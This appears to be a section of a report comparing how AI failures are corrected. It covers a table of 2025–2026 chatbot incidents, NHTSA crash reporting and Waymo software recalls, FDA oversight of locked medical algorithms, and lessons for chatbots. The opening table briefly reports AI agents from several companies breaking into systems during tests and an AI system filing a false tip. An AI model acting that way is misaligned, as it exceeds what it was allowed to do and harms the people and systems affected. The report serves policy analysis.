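| Grok's image editing, 29 December 2025 | By day 5 | Day 6 by the company's account, day 11 by outsiders' | By day 16 | Payment limit, then filters | Public outcry and investigations |
| Claude Code's decline, 4 March 2026 | By day 34 | Day 34 | After day 47 | Product changes reversed or repaired | Customers' complaints |
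| Anthropic's visa applications, May 2026 | 4 to 5 months | By 9 October | 8 October | Internet access cut off in tests, changes to training | Earlier break-ins by AI agents |
| Anthropic's false tip, 18 July 2026 | Day 72 | By day 83 | Day 81 to the police, day 83 to the public | Same as for the visa applications | Earlier break-ins by AI agents |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Google's agents during tests, 2026 | — | — | Nearly two months in Google's case | — | A newspaper's question in Google's case |

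In four of the five failures that the public or customers could see, companies reduced the harm within about three weeks. The fifth, involving Claude Code, took five weeks. For the two deaths and Anthropic's two near misses, the first known mitigation took between 83 days and eight months. Tumbler Ridge fits neither group, because OpenAI banned the account almost immediately but did not tell anyone who could have done more.

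The response times in this comparison are measured from different kinds of events. In the visible cases they start with a launch or an update, but for Raine and Setzer they start with a death, long after the conversations began. Starting from Raine's first questions about suicide would add about three months. The count for Grok's image editing could also start earlier, in August 2025, when requests to undress people began to increase. The first confirmed mitigation would then have taken more than four months instead of 11 days. Companies and plaintiffs can usually defend different start dates, which make the same response look quick or slow.

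Eleven rows are also far too few to average, and they are not a random sample. The hidden failures became known because somebody died, a family sued, or a company searched its records and published what it found. Like the incident databases, the table leaves out failures that companies fixed quietly. It also leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet, whose delays may be longer than any of these. OpenAI appears in four rows partly because so many people use ChatGPT, so the table can't be used to rank the companies by how careful they are.

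In most of the cases, outside pressure came before a substantial change, but that is to be expected given how the cases were chosen. Anthropic's two cases come closest to being exceptions, because no victim, reporter or regulator had asked about them. Even so, the company was searching at a time when break-ins by other agents had prompted people to look for such incidents.

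## How are frozen models in cars and medical devices corrected?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which failures to report and how to fix them, but American law requires makers of driverless cars and medical devices to report certain harms and to correct unsafe products under a regulator's supervision. The models in these products also usually run with frozen weights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In two of them, similar failures occurred after Waymo had installed a fix.

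### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has collected crash reports under a standing order since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to companies the agency names, and there were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Some make or operate systems that do all the driving, and others make driver assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises.

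A company must report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back at the last moment.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opened | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report for this alone |
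| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in certain smaller crashes | 15th of the next month | No report |

The previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

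The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. The company can therefore report a crash without conceding anything about its cause. Doing so is harder under the EU's AI Act.

A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026).

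NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Apart from personal details, companies can ask it to withhold only the name of the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers would probably most like to read the written account.

In May 2026 the agency rejected proposals to require reports of near misses and total mileage, because they would burden companies and change the purpose of the order. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours. But without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The order also doesn't cover dangerous manoeuvres that don't result in a collision, so Waymo did not have to report under it when its cars drove past stopped school buses.

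### What a software recall involves

A recall starts when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a product has a safety defect. The manufacturer files a report describing the defect, the remedy, the number of vehicles involved and the events that led to the decision, and NHTSA publishes it. The manufacturer then normally files eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones.

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can send them new software, so it can correct them without notifying outside owners or bringing the cars to a garage. The recall can come after the repair, as it did in May 2025, when Waymo recalled software that could cause its cars to hit gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only versions older than a November 2024 release. A recall like this gives the regulator and the public a dated account of the failure, but it does not speed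 up the correction.

A company can also file a recall before it has a fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day and decided on a recall four days later. It was still working on the final software fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA (2026) told the company to amend the report once it could describe the remedy.

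The agency can ask for much more than a recall report contains. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), part of its school-bus investigation, NHTSA demanded that Waymo supply video of each incident from at least 30 seconds beforehand, the exact software version, and records of any help from remote staff. It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident and which relevant changes the company had made since March 2020. Waymo faces daily fines if it doesn't supply this information. Engineers would need much the same records to trace a chatbot's bad answer.

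### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers near an American school bus generally have to stop while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. Waymo's software was also meant to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 a release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, says that the fault appeared only with this release.

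| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass school buses in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

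The first repaired cars were on the road 44 days after the first known case, and the last were on the road after 56 days. Waymo wrote a fix instead of reverting to the pre-August release, which did not have the fault. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, and no collisions.

Waymo says its own monitoring identified the first case. NHTSA learned of it from a media report, the only source listed in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The media report described a car in Atlanta that passed close to children getting off a bus on 22 September. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other cases, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

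The Austin school district then documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall in early December but declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

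The fix didn't stop every case. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

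The harm was the same as in the autumn, but the immediate cause was different. The November software had corrected a mistaken calculation about blocking the bus, but it could not protect against a wrong answer from a person. A test of the original software fault alone could therefore have shown that the repair worked while cars were still passing buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a company's remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)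 points out.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27. Then 60 per cent came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell by half, from 2.2 to 1.1. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, and it requested this information in its December 2025 letter. Even if the repair helped, a serious problem remained after the official remedy, and the formal review began almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it.

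### The freeway suspension

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a freeway lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why Waymo's cars could drive into freeway construction zones. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. From 16 June, Waymo installed software meant to keep cars out of these zones, according to the public recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

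*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year.

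Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

The first recall concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

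The second recall concerned the closed lanes and still had no fix at the end of November. Until there is one, keeping the cars off freeways prevents the failure, but it also rules out every freeway trip they would have made safely. This restriction is much easier to enforce than a ban on medical questions to a chatbot, because the car's map shows where the freeways are.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the federal order on crash reports would not have covered them. California was still able to act on the pattern because it controls where driverless cars may operate.

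### Do five recalls mean the cars are unsafe?

Recalls are a poor measure of how safe the cars are overall. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. This is the company's own comparison, but a regulator would need one like it, which accounts for miles as well as crashes, to judge overall safety.

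The figure and the recalls are compatible. An average over 270 million miles can hide a rare but specific weakness. The autumn closures also fell outside the period of the analysis. Nobody was hurt in them, so they would not have added to the count of injury crashes in any case, but they still give road workers in closed lanes good reason for concern.

Five recalls do not show that human drivers are safer than autonomous vehicles. Regulators can recall one piece of software that drives thousands of cars, but they have no similar procedure for the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly may also file more recalls than a careless one. NHTSA is developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, which might eventually let it judge their safety more directly than by counting defects.

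### Locked algorithms in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between locked and adaptive algorithms in medical devices. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive one keeps learning, so the same scan might get a different result next month. Most FDA-authorised AI devices are locked. A chatbot with frozen weights does not quite meet the definition of locked, because it picks its words partly at random.

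A locked algorithm can still become less accurate if its inputs change. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly sharper images, software that looks for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) may miss more of them, even though its weights haven't changed.

Device makers must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a substantial risk to the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. NHTSA has declined to require this kind of near-miss reporting for cars.

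Reporting systems depend on someone noticing the error. A car crash is obvious, but when diagnostic software misses a nodule, its result looks the same as it would for a healthy scan. If the patient develops advanced cancer two years later, the doctors may never go back to the old image, and if they do, they may blame the radiologist who agreed with the software. The number of adverse event reports is therefore a poor measure of how often a diagnostic model is wrong.

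### Which AI devices companies recall

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lee, Patel and colleagues, matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or losses of function. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

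The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use quickly exposed. Recalls were also concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, which fits that explanation. But the sample partly explains the timing, because the number of AI devices had been growing fast, and a device authorised in 2023 could have had an early recall by the end of the study but not a late one. A recall may also concern a device's hardware or ordinary software, so the study is better evidence about AI-enabled products than about the models inside them.

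Companies start most device recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. As with cars, a "recall" may be a software correction that leaves the product in use.

### Approving updates in advance

The maker of a medical device ordinarily needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates but also delays good ones. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without another review.

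The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan list the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the lung software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but not adding a new use such as detecting heart disease.

An invented rule shows how the testing part could work. The maker must test each update on scans it has never used for training, and may release the update only if it is confident that the software finds more than 90 per cent of nodules. If it finds a share p of the nodules in n scans that each contain one, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is approximately

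p − 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

Suppose an update finds 93 per cent of nodules. If it was tested on 400 scans, the lower end of the confidence interval is 90.5 per cent and the maker can release it. The same score on 100 scans gives a lower end of 88 per cent, which is too low for release. A real plan would also limit false alarms, since software could find every nodule by flagging every scan.

A plan of this kind lets a company correct a foreseen weakness quickly. It also commits the company to a test before the results are known, which removes the temptation to choose whichever test the new version passes. The plan doesn't help with faults nobody foresaw, and a significant repair to one of those still needs a new review.

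### What could carry over to chatbots

| | Robotaxis | AI medical devices | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Crashes, but not every dangerous manoeuvre | Deaths, injuries and some malfunctions; missed diagnoses are hard to see | Few clear events, and disputed causes |
| Known operator | Usually the company that runs the fleet | A hospital or patient, with a known maker | The company for its own app; often nobody identifiable for downloaded weights |
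| Regulator with recall power | Yes | Yes | In the EU, for serious cases; no equivalent general power in the US |
| Defined use | Driving, in approved places and conditions | The purpose the FDA authorised | Almost anything a user asks |

Reporting based on notice would be the easiest feature to transfer. A developer would have to report a death linked to its chatbot when it received a credible complaint or lawsuit, and investigators could determine the cause later. An authority would get some weak reports, but NHTSA's experience suggests that an office can handle thousands a year if each is short and follows a standard form. The duty would have to cover only severe outcomes to keep the number manageable.

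A recall report could also work for chatbots. After a serious failure, the developer would have to publish when the first known case occurred, when staff identified the cause, which versions had the fault and when the repair reached every product. In the Grok image-editing case, outsiders had to assemble much of this from news reports, tests and a letter from the company's lawyers. A regulator could then reopen the case if the failure continued, as NHTSA did with the school buses. The Waymo cases suggest that this follow-up matters at least as much as the first report. Waymo had a clearly defined task, a harm that could be counted and full control of its fleet, yet it announced repairs that proved incomplete.

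Advance approval of updates is harder to apply to general-purpose models because it depends on a defined use. The FDA can ask whether updated lung software still finds nodules, but no plan could list every use of a general-purpose model. An update can also improve the model for one use and make it worse for another, as the Gemini Flash update did. A developer could still get a plan approved for a narrower product, such as a hospital assistant that only answers questions about prescriptions, or for a single safeguard around a general-purpose model.

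Chatbots have no good equivalent of a crash rate either. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of a car's exposure to crashes, but a million requests to rewrite emails don't carry the same risk as a million conversations with people in distress. A regulator could ask for the number of conversations on a sensitive subject, but the company would use its own classifier to determine which ones counted.

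Recall works least well for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer doesn't control the copies. Waymo, by contrast, could take 4,488 cars off the freeways because it controlled all of them.
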